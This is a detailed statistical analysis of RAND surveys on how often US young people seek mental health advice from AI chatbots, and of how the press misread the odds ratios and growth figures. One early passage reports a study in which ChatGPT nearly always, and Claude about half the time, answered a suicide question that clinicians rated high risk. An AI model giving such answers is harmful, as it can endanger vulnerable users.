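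McBain said on RAND's podcast that nobody knows whether advice from general-purpose chatbots improves depression or anxiety, or even makes people feel better afterward. Hao Yu, another author, told the Harvard Gazette that researchers still need to test whether the advice is helpful and accurate. McBain also argued on the podcast that people would probably stop using chatbots if the responses were lousy. Repeated use does suggest that people get something out of it, but people also go back to what flatters them, and most users in the November survey did not go back every month.

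Judging quality requires looking at the replies or at what happens to users. McBain's team examined replies in a separate study that McBain described on the podcast. Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous an answer could be, and the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots gave no direct answers to the riskiest questions, but they differed widely on those just below that level. ChatGPT nearly always answered one question that clinicians rated high risk, Claude answered it about half the time and Gemini refused. Those were 2025 models, and McBain cautioned that newer ones may behave differently. User ratings could not have revealed these differences, since someone looking for dangerous information might well find a direct answer helpful.

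For evidence of how chatbots affect users, McBain pointed to studies of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers developed specifically for mental health. Those studies found some improvement in symptoms, but McBain warned against assuming that ChatGPT or Gemini would have the same effect.

### Whom they told

The three disclosure figures add up to more than 100% because a user could tell both a friend and an adult. Since 36.7% of users had told someone, at least 7.7% must have told both. The figures for friends and adults only make sense as shares of all users, which is how KPRC presents them. AJMC introduces them as shares of those who had told someone, but that would mean most of that group had told neither a friend nor a trusted adult.

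Among users, 83.6% had not told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. This figure is more relevant to parents and doctors than the 63.3%, and it is larger because many users confided only in a friend. The researchers worry that clinicians may be unaware of influential or inaccurate advice their patients have received.

The 63.3% of users who told no one were not necessarily hiding their use. More than half of users sought advice less than once a month, and a student who once asked ChatGPT how to relax before a test may not have thought it worth mentioning. The group may also include someone who wrote to it about self-harm every night and deleted the conversations. The published accounts don't give users' reasons or break down disclosure by frequency of use. If most weekly users also told no one, that would be more worrying than the overall figure.

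If the most secretive users also hid their chatbot use from RAND by answering no, both the 19.2% and the 63.3% would be too low.

### The comparison with counseling

According to KPRC, the researchers emphasize in the paper that the share who used chatbots for mental health advice (19.2%) is not directly comparable with the share who received counseling (19.8%). RAND's release puts the two figures side by side without that caution, so readers could easily conclude that chatbots are now as common a source of help as counselors.

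The same 1,009 people were probably not asked about counseling, although the release suggests they were. The only measure of professional help that McBain and colleagues list in their abstract is whether respondents had spoken with a physician. That is a much easier criterion to meet than having received counseling. In a federal survey from 2021 and 2022 that Panchal analyzes, 55% of teenagers had discussed their mental or emotional health with a health care provider in the past year, while only 20% had received therapy or counseling.

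The 19.8% may instead come from another survey, since several federal surveys have produced similar numbers. *Regional Variation in Mental Health and Well-Being Among US Adolescents* reports a similar number from the National Health Interview Survey, a large household survey. The California School Boards Association summarizes federal treatment figures in *Data on youth mental health, substance use*.

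| Where the figure appears | Who and when | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panchal | Ages 12 to 17, 2021–22 | Therapy or counseling in the past year | 20% |
| *Regional Variation in Mental Health and Well-Being Among US Adolescents* | Ages 12 to 17, 2024 | Therapy or counseling | 17.3% |
| Kiplagat and colleagues | Grades 9 to 12, 2025 | Counseling or therapy from a health professional in the past year | 18.6% |
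| CSBA | Ages 12 to 17, 2024 | Outpatient mental health treatment | 21.3% |
| CSBA | Ages 12 to 17, 2024 | Any mental health treatment | 28.5% |

The 20% is the closest match, since 19.8% rounds to it and KPRC describes the 19.8% as a share of "adolescents." But nothing published with the RAND study confirms the connection. The CDC's high school figure cannot be the source, because Kiplagat and colleagues published it in October 2026, four months after the RAND study. Alternatively, RAND may have asked its own respondents about counseling and left the question out of the abstract.

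The chatbot figure is hard to compare with the counseling figure because it covers any use at any time, while surveys of counseling usually ask about the past year. The share who had asked a chatbot for advice in the past year was probably between 8.2%, the share who did so at least monthly, and 19.2%, the share who had ever done so. If the counseling figure covers only ages 12 to 17, it also leaves out the age group that uses chatbots most.

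The amount of help differs too. One message to My AI counts as chatbot use, while a person in counseling has met with a professional at least once and may have done so every week for a year. We also don't know how many people are in both groups. About 39% of young people would have had one kind of help or the other if no chatbot users were in counseling, but if all of them were, the total would be just the share in counseling.

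The federal figures also depend on how treatment is defined. Among teenagers of the same age in the same year, 21.3% had outpatient visits, while 28.5% received any mental health treatment, which includes prescription medication. A chatbot figure of 19.2% could look nearly equal to the share getting professional help or well below it, depending on which federal figure is used for comparison.

### What the survey did not ask

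RAND did not ask users which chatbot they had used, as Psychiatric News Alert notes. The results therefore can't show whether most of them used a general assistant like ChatGPT or a character on Character.AI, or how any one company's product performs.

The researchers also did not ask what the conversations were about or what the chatbots replied. According to AJMC, they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about the advice's safety, quality or clinical appropriateness.

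Neither survey recorded diagnoses, so researchers still need to study how AI affects young people with existing mental health conditions, as Brown University School of Public Health (2025) noted about the earlier survey. A chatbot conversation could harm someone with severe depression if it delays treatment, but the same conversation may be harmless for someone having a bad week.

Neither the abstract nor any press account mentions a question about what users did next. A teenager who took a chatbot's suggestion to talk to her mother and another who decided she no longer needed to see her therapist would both have rated the advice as helpful if they liked it.

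## Which young people reported more use

A quarter of females had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, as had 24.1% of people aged 18 to 21 and 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health, according to *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* in Becker's Behavioral Health. All three shares exceed the national figure of 19.2%. McBain and colleagues report the differences between groups as adjusted odds ratios, which some news outlets misread.

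### Odds and odds ratios

Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. If 50 of 200 females have asked a chatbot for advice, the share is 25%, but the odds are 50 to 150, or 0.333. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, and it equals 1 when the two groups have the same odds.

| | Sought advice | Did not | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 females | 50 | 150 | 25% | 0.333 |
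| 200 males | 27 | 173 | 13.5% | 0.156 |

The odds ratio in this example is 0.333 divided by 0.156, or about 2.14. The counts are made up, but the shares are close to the survey's. Half the population is male, so if 25% of females and 19.2% of everyone had sought advice, about 13.4% of males had too. The published odds ratio for females compared with males, adjusted for other traits, is 2.10.

### How the adjustment works

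Suppose the females in a sample are older, on average, than the males. Some of the apparent difference between the sexes would then really be a difference between ages. Researchers use logistic regression to separate the two by fitting an equation with all the traits in it at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that a person has sought advice, so p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each x is 1 if the person has a trait, such as being female, and 0 if not. Software finds the values of b that make the respondents' answers as likely as possible. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of b gives the adjusted odds ratio for that trait, with the other traits held fixed. For sex, b is about 0.742, which gives an odds ratio of 2.10.

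McBain and colleagues included age, sex, race and ethnicity, census region, whether the respondent lived in or around a city, and whether they had discussed mental health with a clinician in the past six months.

Odds ratios from the same model can be multiplied to compare people who differ in several ways. If a boy aged 12 to 14 who has not spoken with a physician has a 5% chance of having asked a chatbot for advice, the odds for an otherwise similar woman aged 18 to 21 who has spoken with a physician are 2.10 × 3.65 × 1.89, or about 14.5, times as high. Her chance is therefore about 43%. This calculation assumes that being female multiplies the odds by the same amount at every age, and the researchers do not say in their abstract whether they checked this.

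The adjustment also covers only the traits in the model, which do not include family income or how much a person uses chatbots for other things. If 20-year-olds ask chatbots about everything more often than 13-year-olds do, they will ask about their feelings more often too, even if they are no more inclined to seek emotional support.

### Why an odds ratio is not "times as likely"

AJMC reported that respondents aged 18 to 21 were "nearly 4 times as likely" as those aged 12 to 14 to have used a chatbot for advice, and KPRC reported that females were "more than twice as likely" as males to have done so. Both outlets treated odds ratios as ratios of probabilities.

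Suppose 10% of the younger group had sought advice. Their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 3.65 gives odds of 0.406 for the older group, and dividing 0.406 by 1.406 converts those odds to a share of about 29%. The older group would therefore be 2.9 times as likely to have sought advice, rather than nearly four times. That ratio would be 3.6 if the younger group's share were 1%, and 1.6 if it were 50%.

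The gap between an odds ratio and a ratio of probabilities is small for rare outcomes and grows as the outcome becomes more common. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that the odds ratio can substantially overstate the ratio of probabilities once more than 10% of people have the outcome. According to *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, reporters and readers naturally take an odds ratio to mean "times more likely," even when researchers word their results carefully. In its malaria testing example, the odds ratio was 2.7 but the ratio of probabilities was only 1.45.

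The press made the same mistake in 1999, when it reported that doctors were 40% less likely to recommend a heart procedure for Black women. The White House held meetings about the claim and there was talk of congressional hearings, according to California Healthline's *Racism Link in Cardiac Care Overstated*. The researchers and the journal's editors later agreed that the odds ratios had been confusing. If doctors refer 90% of one group, for example, an odds ratio of 0.6 means they refer about 84% of the other, so the second group is about 6% less likely to be referred, not 40%.

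The table converts the RAND results in the same way.

| Comparison | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Approximate shares | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Females and males | 2.10 | 1.36 to 3.23 | 25% and 13.5% | 1.9 |
| Ages 18 to 21 and ages 12 to 14 | 3.65 | 1.98 to 6.74 | 24.1% and 8% | 3.0 |
| Spoke with a physician and did not | 1.89 | 1.18 to 3.03 | 27.7% and 17% | 1.6 |
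| Monthly use among users only: Black and White | 5.45 | 1.44 to 20.66 | 75% and 35% | 2.1 |

Becker's reports the shares for females, people aged 18 to 21 and those who had spoken with a physician. The lower share in each of those rows is an estimate calculated from the odds ratio, assuming the adjustment made no difference. The 35% in the last row is an assumption, which seems plausible because 42.8% of all users sought advice at least monthly.

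### Age

The odds ratio of 3.65 compares young adults with the youngest respondents, aged 12 to 14. RAND's release compares ages 18 to 21 with ages 12 to 17, and that gap is much smaller. People aged 18 to 21 make up about 37% of the population surveyed. If 24.1% of them had sought advice, about 16% of minors must have done so to produce the overall 19.2%. Young adults were therefore about one and a half times as likely as minors to have asked a chatbot for advice.

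If about 8% of those aged 12 to 14 had sought advice, these figures imply that about 24% of those aged 15 to 17 had too, practically the same share as among young adults. This estimate is rough, and would fall to about 19% if the true odds ratio were 1.98, the bottom of its range. But the large difference seems to come at around age 15 rather than at 18.

McBain and colleagues suggest that young adults may use chatbots more because mental health conditions are more common among them, they have greater access to smartphones or their parents supervise them less, according to *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026), a MedPage Today report. If moving out of the family home were the main reason, reported use should jump at 18. It should also jump at 18 if minors hid their use because a parent had approved the survey, since RAND needed permission for 17-year-olds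 as well as 12-year-olds. Phones and gradually loosening supervision fit a rise in the mid-teens better.

The survey asked whether respondents had "ever" used a chatbot, and the youngest have also had fewer years in which they were likely to try one. A 12-year-old in the survey was about nine when ChatGPT came out.

### Sex

Differences in age, region, race or recent conversations with a physician explain almost none of the gap between females and males. The odds ratio is about 2.15 from the unadjusted shares and 2.10 in the model that adjusts for these factors.

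The Independent's *1 in 5 American adolescents have gone to an AI chatbot* (2026) points out that teenage girls have worse mental health than boys. That could well be the main reason girls reported more use, but the RAND data can't confirm it, because two other explanations would produce the same result. Upset girls may be more inclined than equally upset boys to ask for advice, whether from a friend or from ChatGPT. Or boys may be less willing to say in a survey that they felt sad or nervous and wanted help, and a boy who asked Gemini how to stop thinking about a breakup might remember it as looking something up.

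To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare girls and boys with similar levels of distress. Co-author Hao Yu told MedPage Today that the reasons some groups use chatbots more than others are a question for future research.

### Young people who had spoken with a physician

AJMC takes the higher use in this group as a sign that chatbots can work alongside formal care rather than simply replace it. The Independent instead suggests that some young people may still need care that traditional services are not providing.

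Both readings are possible, but it is also possible that neither behavior affects the other. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 young people are in serious distress. Of those 300, 40% talk to a doctor and 40% ask a chatbot, with neither choice affecting the other. Among the remaining 700, 10% do each, again independently.

| | Talked to a doctor | Of these, asked a chatbot | Did not talk to a doctor | Of these, asked a chatbot |
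|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in distress | 120 | 48 | 180 | 72 |
| 700 others | 70 | 7 | 630 | 63 |
| All 1,000 | 190 | 55 (28.9%) | 810 | 135 (16.7%) |

The totals are very close to the survey's approximate 27.7% and 17%, and the odds ratio is 2.04. But within each group, people who talked to a doctor were exactly as likely to ask a chatbot as people who did not, so distress produces the entire association.

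McBain and colleagues did not ask about diagnoses, so they cannot tell whether this is what happened. Even that question would have missed the many distressed teenagers who have not been diagnosed.

Another problem is that the physician question covers only the past six months, while the chatbot question covers any time. A girl who asked My AI about her parents' divorce at 14 and spoke with her pediatrician about anxiety at 16 counts as having done both. Becker's claim that chatbot use "often coincided with traditional care" therefore goes beyond the data. It is also an odd description of the result, since 72% of those who had recently spoken with a physician had never used a chatbot for advice.

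The researchers' abstract uses "clinician" in its list of traits but "physician" in its description of the question. If respondents saw "physician," a student who sees a psychologist every week but has not discussed mental health with a doctor would have answered no. A yes could mean only that the respondent answered a doctor's question about mood at a routine checkup.

More than half of chatbot users had probably not discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months, even though young people who had were more likely to report chatbot use. The shares in the results table imply that roughly a fifth of all young people had spoken with a physician, and that this group made up about 30% of chatbot users. That share could be closer to 45% if adjustment shrank the odds ratio somewhat.

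### Monthly use among Black and White users

Among people who had sought advice from a chatbot, the odds of doing so at least monthly were 5.45 times as high for Black users as for White users. This is the largest odds ratio in the study and the least certain. The comparison excludes people who had never sought such advice, so it does not show that Black young people are more likely to turn to chatbots in the first place.

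AJMC described Black users as "more than 5 times as likely" to seek advice monthly, but the study's figure of 5.45 is an odds ratio. It would mean five times as likely only if about 2% of White users sought advice monthly, which is incompatible with 42.8% of all users doing so. MedPage Today described monthly users as five times more likely to be Black than White, which is also wrong because there are far more White users to begin with.

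If the sample had about 190 users and their racial makeup matched that of the population, about 25 would be Black and 95 White. Based on the shares in the results table, about 19 of the Black users and 33 of the White users would have sought advice monthly, so White monthly users would still outnumber Black ones.

These counts are guesses, but they would produce a confidence interval about as wide as the published one. With these counts, the odds ratio would fall from about 6.0 to 3.3 if only three of the 19 Black monthly users had answered "less than monthly." If the share of White users who sought advice monthly is again taken as 35%, the share of Black users who did so could range from 44% to 92% across the published interval.

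Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023) discuss a more extreme case in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*. A study of 158 heart patients found that vascular disease multiplied the odds of a blood clot by 7.83, with an interval of 1.19 to 52.53. Only five of the patients had vascular disease, and two of those had clots. If one of the two had not had a clot, the odds ratio would have been 2.9.

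In *Bias in odds ratios by logistic regression modelling and sample size*, Nemes, Jonasson and colleagues (2009) also found in simulations that logistic regression systematically exaggerates odds ratios, pushing them away from 1, when samples are small or moderate. Gosho and colleagues recommend methods that use a prior assumption about plausible values to make extreme estimates less extreme. One version assumes a 95% probability that the true odds ratio lies between 1/39 and 39. Applied roughly to the RAND result, it lowers the odds ratio from 5.45 to about 4.4.

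The width of the interval is another reason to expect the true ratio to be smaller. Researchers usually call an odds ratio statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes 1. With an interval this wide, only an odds ratio above about 3.8 would be significant. If the true ratio were 2, the study could have found a significant difference in that direction only by overestimating it.

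The researchers speculate that Black young people may feel that professionals are less responsive to their needs, or may have less access to professional services. The survey didn't measure either directly. If the researchers adjusted this result for conversations with a physician, as they did in their main analysis, lack of contact with doctors is a less likely explanation, although one yes-or-no question is a poor measure of access to care. According to KPRC, the researchers caution that this comparison used a relatively small sample and needs further study.

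### How many differences could be due to chance

A researcher who compares enough groups will eventually find a difference that is not real. With the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 will look significant even if the groups are identical.

If McBain and colleagues grouped respondents by age, race and region as they had in the earlier survey, their model contains 11 comparisons. Running it on all four outcomes they measured (any use, frequency, helpfulness and disclosure) would give 44 comparisons. If no group really differed from any other, about two of the 44 would still look significant. The chance of at least one false finding would be around 90%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

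The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 44 comparisons, a difference would need a p-value below about 0.001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. The published confidence intervals imply these values:

| Comparison | Approximate p-value | Below 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
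| Age | 0.00003 | Yes |
| Sex | 0.0008 | Yes |
| Spoke with a physician | 0.008 | No |
| Monthly use, Black and White users | 0.01 | No |

The correction is strict, so a difference that fails it may still be real. The physician result is probably real despite its p-value, because it would be surprising if young people who discuss their mental health with a doctor were no more likely than others to ask a chatbot about it. There was no similarly strong reason to expect the difference in monthly use.

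Finding the same difference in a second survey is better evidence than any statistical correction. In the earlier survey, McBain and colleagues found a similar age difference but no significant difference by sex, and the only significant racial difference was in how helpful users found the advice. Age is therefore the best supported of the four differences, and monthly use by race is the least supported.

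Groups may differ even where no difference was reported. Neither the abstract nor RAND's release reports a difference by region or metropolitan status, and no account mentions one between Black and White respondents in having ever sought advice. The difference between Black and White respondents would have needed an odds ratio of about 1.9 to reach significance, or roughly 19% of one group against 31% of the other. The survey could easily have missed a smaller real difference, such as 19% against 25%.

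Yu told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots have particular advantages for people in rural or remote areas, where mental health professionals are scarce. If young people there were already using chatbots to make up for the shortage, use should be higher outside metropolitan areas. The researchers had the data to check this, but the published accounts include no result.

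## The earlier survey that found about 1 in 8

The earlier survey's estimate of 13.1% is based on 112 young people who said they had sought mental health advice from AI. Only 32 of them were aged 18 to 21, but after weighting, those 32 account for well over half of the estimate.

McBain and colleagues surveyed the respondents in February and March 2025, although a co-author quoted by Brown University School of Public Health dates the finding to "late 2025." According to Psychiatric Times, co-author Jonathan Cantor said that a shortage of mental health services for children and adolescents had made the team wonder whether these young people were turning to AI. The National Institute of Mental Health funded the study but had no role in its design or the decision to publish it.

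### Two panels in one sample

The researchers contacted 2,125 members of two probability panels, RAND's American Life Panel and KnowledgePanel, which the polling company Ipsos runs, and 1,058 (49.8%) responded. RAND's youth panel had only 1,138 members at the time, so KnowledgePanel probably supplied at least nearly half of the people contacted. The paper doesn't report the split between the panels or separate results for each.

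Ipsos recruits much as RAND does. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel*, the company draws home addresses from the US Postal Service's file and sends each one a letter, a reminder postcard and a follow-up letter. About five weeks after the first mailing, it phones households that have not replied, if it can match their address to a landline. People can join on paper, by phone or online. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025) adds that the company gives households without internet access a tablet and pays for their data. It also selects extra homes from groups that are hard to recruit or keep, including households with young adults.

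Unlike RAND, Ipsos tries to sign up every household member aged 13 or older, so a 19-year-old can join even if a parent already has. A parent must consent before a minor can join. In most surveys of teenagers, Ipsos selects parents from the panel and reaches the teenagers through them. For Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, for instance, Ipsos questioned pairs of one teenager and one parent. Any 12-year-olds from KnowledgePanel in McBain and colleagues' survey must also have come through a parent, since they were too young to be members. Those parents may have known what the survey was about, as in RAND's "yellow light" group.

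Some evidence suggests that people who refuse to join KnowledgePanel resemble those who join. According to Ipsos, researchers phoned more than 600 refusers and found that they did not differ significantly from panel members in risk factors for alcohol dependence. But Ipsos sells access to the panel, and a study of drinking is weak evidence about how teenagers use chatbots.

### The questions and the main results

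Respondents first saw a definition of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, with ChatGPT, Gemini and My AI as examples. They said whether they had ever used it, and then whether they had sought "advice or help" from it when feeling sad, angry or nervous. They also reported how often they did so and how helpful the advice was.

McBain and colleagues do not report how many respondents had ever used generative AI, so the 86.9% who had not used it for mental health advice include an unknown number who had never used it at all. If half of all young people had used generative AI by then, the 13.1% who had used it for advice would be about a quarter of those users.

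Of the estimated 5.4 million users, 65.5% sought advice at least monthly and 92.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

The adjusted odds ratio for people aged 18 to 21, compared with younger adolescents, was 3.99 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34). Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2025) reported this as "about four times as likely," but the ratio of the actual shares is smaller. The 22.2% share for ages 18 to 21 is about 3.6 times the share for ages 12 to 14 and 2.8 times the share for everyone under 18.

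Females and males did not differ significantly, but the survey could easily have missed a real difference. With this sample, a gap of less than about five and a half percentage points, such as 15.5% of females and 10.5% of males, would not have been significant.

### The 147 respondents aged 18 to 21

A figure in the paper shows the unweighted number of respondents and users in each age group. It omits three of the 1,058 respondents, presumably because they skipped the question. The table's last column multiplies each group's unweighted share of users by its share of the population.

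| Age | Respondents | Users | Share of respondents | Share of population | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 | 433 | 27 | 6.2% | 30.0% | 1.9 |
| 15 to 17 | 475 | 53 | 11.2% | 33.0% | 3.7 |
| 18 to 21 | 147 | 32 | 21.8% | 37.0% | 8.1 |
| All | 1,055 | 112 | 10.6% | 100% | 13.6 |

Correcting for age alone raises the estimate from 10.6% to 13.6%. The published figure, 13.1%, is slightly lower because the researchers also weighted for other traits. At its published rate of 22.2%, the oldest group accounts for 8.2 of the 13.1 percentage points, or 63%.

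Panels of adults can reach minors more easily than people who have just turned 18. They can recruit a 14-year-old through any panel member in the same home, while a 20-year-old usually has to have joined the panel themselves. That may be why people aged 18 to 21 made up only 13.9% of the sample, though the paper does not explain the shortage.

The textbook margin of error for the 22.2% is:

1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778 / 147) = 0.067

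A margin of 6.7 percentage points either way gives a range of 15.5% to 28.9%, or roughly 2.4 to 4.4 million people. Even if the figures for minors were exactly right, the national estimate could be anywhere from 10.6% to 15.6% because of this uncertainty alone.

The true margin is probably larger, because respondents within the age group also have unequal weights. The published interval for the age odds ratio, 1.90 to 8.34, gives a rough idea of how much larger. If the comparison is with ages 12 to 14, the raw counts would produce an interval of about 2.4 to 7.3. The wider published interval corresponds to a design effect of about 1.8, which would widen the range for the 22.2% to between 13% and 31%.

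Some of that extra width may come from differences in weight among respondents in the same age group. The researchers adjusted for parents' marital status, and in their table the share of respondents whose parents never married rises from 21.6% before weighting to 37.4% after. If everyone in the same age group had about the same weight, that increase would require roughly 80% of the respondents aged 18 to 21 to have parents who never married, compared with 12% of the minors. By the same calculation, only 8% of the older group would have a parent with a bachelor's degree, compared with 47% of the minors.

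Parents' marital status and education do not change that much when a child turns 18. The panels may instead have recorded many of the older respondents' own marital status and education, as they would for other adult members. If so, it would have been hard to separate the effect of being 18 or older from the effects of being unmarried and not having a degree, making the age odds ratio less certain. This is only an inference from the totals, and weighting for other traits could explain part of the pattern.

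### What the age imbalance does to the 13.1%

When the sample is weighted to match the population's ages, each minor counts about 0.73 times and each respondent aged 18 to 21 counts 2.66 times. The weights average 1 and their squares average about 1.45, so the age weights alone give a design effect of about 1.45. By that measure, the 1,058 responses are about as informative as 730 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error for the 13.1% is 2.4 points.

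Even this understates the uncertainty, because the formula treats answers as equally variable in every age group. They vary most among people aged 18 to 21, whose share of users is closest to half, and the survey has the fewest respondents in that group. Calculating the uncertainty separately for each age group gives a margin of about 2.7 percentage points, or a range of 10.4% to 15.8%, which is 4.3 to 6.5 million people. The 147 respondents aged 18 to 21 account for about four-fifths of the variance.

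A sample of the same size that matched the population's mix of ages would have included about 390 people aged 18 to 21 and had a margin of error of about 2.0 points. A matching sample of about 580 people would have been as precise as the one the researchers had.

### What the 112 users can show

The age imbalance affects the results about users even more. People aged 18 to 21 are 29% of the users in the sample but about 63% after weighting, so the 112 users give only about as much precision as 71 equally weighted ones. The margin of error for the 65.5% who sought advice at least monthly is about 11 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to about three-quarters.

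McBain and colleagues break down the answers on frequency as follows:

| Answer | Users |
|---|---|
| Daily or almost daily | 10 |
| Once per week or more | 28 |
| Once per month or more | 41 |
| Hardly ever | 30 |
| Never | 3 |

Before weighting, 79 of the 112 users (70.5%) sought advice at least monthly. Weighting lowers this to 65.5%, so the older users probably sought advice somewhat less often than the younger ones.

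Three people said they had sought advice from AI and then said they never did so. They may have misread a question or meant that they no longer did it. Counting them as nonusers would lower the national estimate by about 0.2 percentage points if all three were minors, and by about 0.8 if all three were 18 or older.

Thirty-one users called the advice very helpful, 73 somewhat helpful and only eight not helpful. The survey's one statistically significant racial difference is based on those eight answers. The odds of finding the advice helpful were 0.15 times as high for Black users as for White users (95% confidence interval, 0.04 to 0.65).

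The sample included 103 Black respondents. If they used AI for advice at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 11 Black users and 61 White ones. If three users in each group found the advice unhelpful, then 73% of Black users and 95% of White users found it helpful. The odds ratio would be about 0.14, close to the published result. If one of those three Black users had answered "somewhat helpful" instead, it would be 0.23.

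The model was also too complicated for so few answers, so the 0.15 may well exaggerate the difference. If the researchers grouped respondents as they did in their table, the model estimated 13 differences between groups from eight "not helpful" answers.

McBain and colleagues suggest that the result may reflect gaps in cultural competency, so that chatbots' answers may fit some groups' experiences less well than others'. That is plausible, but the survey is very weak evidence for it. Cantor said the study could not determine the reasons for the difference (Dolan, 2025, *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*).

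### The researchers' own caveats

McBain and colleagues say that their sample was modest and that the findings for people aged 18 to 21 call for caution because it included only 147 of them. They do not mention that this age group accounts for most of the national estimate, so the caution should also apply to the 13.1%. Psychiatric News opens with the estimate of more than 5 million users, but repeats the warning for the age comparison and not for that estimate.

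The researchers also acknowledge possible bias from people who did not respond and from how respondents answered. They did not ask which AI tools respondents used or what advice they sought. Their results cover only English speakers with internet access, even though Ipsos also recruits in Spanish and provides tablets to offline homes.

The researchers think the rate of use is high because AI advice is cheap, immediate and seemingly private, especially for young people who are unlikely to receive counseling. These are reasonable guesses, but none of the four questions that Psychiatric News lists asked why respondents used AI or whether they had received counseling. Cantor told Dolan that the aim was only to describe current use and that the results should not be read as showing cause and effect.

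As of December 2026, a search of PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, shows no correction or published reply to the paper.

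## Whether the two surveys show a rise of more than 40% in a year

RAND puts the growth in the first sentence of its release: use of AI chatbots for mental health advice "rose by more than 40% over the past year." For that to be right, six things have to be true:

1. Going from 13.1% to 19.2% is an increase of more than 40%.
2. The difference is too large to be an accident of who answered.
3. Both surveys asked the same question.
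4. Both surveys drew on the same kinds of young people.
5. The surveys took place a year apart.
6. If more young people have ever sought advice from a chatbot, young people are seeking more of it.

The arithmetic is right, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But the researchers changed both the question and the panels, and the surveys were eight or nine months apart, not a year. The share of young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots at least monthly did not grow.

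### The size of the increase

The share in the second survey was 6.1 percentage points higher than in the first, an increase of 47%. RAND's "more than 40%" is therefore correct, if a little low. According to KPRC, the researchers gave a closer figure in the paper's key findings, where they described an increase of nearly half.

AJMC reported "a 6.1% increase in 1 year," but the increase was 6.1 percentage points. A 6.1% increase would have taken the share from 13.1% to only 13.9%, or about 340,000 more young people instead of 2.6 million.

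The Harvard Gazette's 60% is too high, probably because it is based on the rounded shares of one in eight and one in five. Rounding lowers the first share from 13.1% to 12.5% and raises the second from 19.2% to 20%, which widens the gap from 6.1 to 7.5 percentage points. The relative increase grows further because that gap is divided by a smaller starting share.

RAND's July commentary *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), written by one of the study's authors, describes the rise in the same sentence as "about 1 in 8 to about 1 in 5" and "more than a 40% increase". Both are fair descriptions of the results, but a rise from exactly 1 in 8 to exactly 1 in 5 would be 60%.

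Comparing numbers of people gives yet another answer.

| What someone compares | Increase |
|---|---|
| 13.1% and 19.2% | 47% |
| 13% and 19% | 46% |
| 1 in 8 and 1 in 5 | 60% |
| 5.4 million and 8.2 million people | 52% |

The number of users rose by a larger percentage than their share of young people did because the researchers scaled the two surveys up to different totals, 41.1 million young people in the earlier one and 42.8 million in November. The second total is 4% higher, but the number of Americans aged 12 to 21 did not grow that much in under a year. About 220,000 of the 2.8 million additional users come from the larger total rather than from increased chatbot use.

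### Whether chance could explain it

RAND's release and the abstract give no confidence interval for the rise. The ranges below are an outside calculation based on the published shares and sample sizes.

Each survey has its own sampling error, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines the two. For separate samples, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(d × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂])

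Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and d is the design effect, which is assumed to be the same in both surveys. With a design effect of 2, this becomes:

1.96 × √(2 × [0.131 × 0.869/1,058 + 0.192 × 0.808/1,009]) = 0.045

The rise is therefore 6.1 percentage points, plus or minus 4.5. Applying a similar formula to the logarithm of the ratio between the shares gives the range for the relative increase.

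| Design effect in both surveys | Rise in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 2.9 to 9.3 | 20% to 79% |
| 1.7 | 2.0 to 10.2 | 13% to 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 to 10.6 | 10% to 95% |

A design effect of 2 is slightly cautious for the November survey, whose published intervals imply about 1.7, but it may be too low for the earlier survey, because so much of the 13.1% depends on 147 people aged 18 to 21. If their answers also had very unequal weights, as the published age comparison suggests, the margin for the 13.1% could be about 3.6 points. The range for the rise would then be 1.3 to 10.9 points.

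None of these ranges includes zero. A range would include zero only if the design effect exceeded about 3.7 in both surveys. With a design effect of 2, fewer than 1 in 100 pairs of surveys of an unchanged population would differ by this much.

The size of the rise is much less certain than the fact that use rose. If the true share rose from 15% to 18%, both well within the surveys' margins of error, the increase would be 20%. If it rose from 11% to 20%, the increase would be 82%. Considering only sampling error, the true increase is only somewhat more likely to be above 40% than below it.

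### Which ages account for the rise

Almost all of the measured growth was among minors. The table compares the published shares for people aged 18 to 21 with the shares they imply for everyone younger.

| Age | Earlier survey | November 2025 survey | Change (points) | Contribution to the national rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 17 | 7.8% | 16.3% | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 18 to 21 | 22.2% | 24.1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
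| All | 13.1% | 19.2% | 6.1 | 6.1 |

So the share roughly doubled among minors and barely changed among young adults. Most of the growth seems to have been among those aged 15 to 17, where the share rose from about 11% in the earlier survey to perhaps 19% to 24% in November.

The small change among young adults is very uncertain, since the earlier figure for them could easily be off by seven points. If the true share of young adults using chatbots for mental health advice in early 2025 was 17%, the national starting figure would have been about 11%, and the rise to 19.2% would be 72%. If the true share was 27%, the starting figure would have been nearly 15% and the rise 29%.

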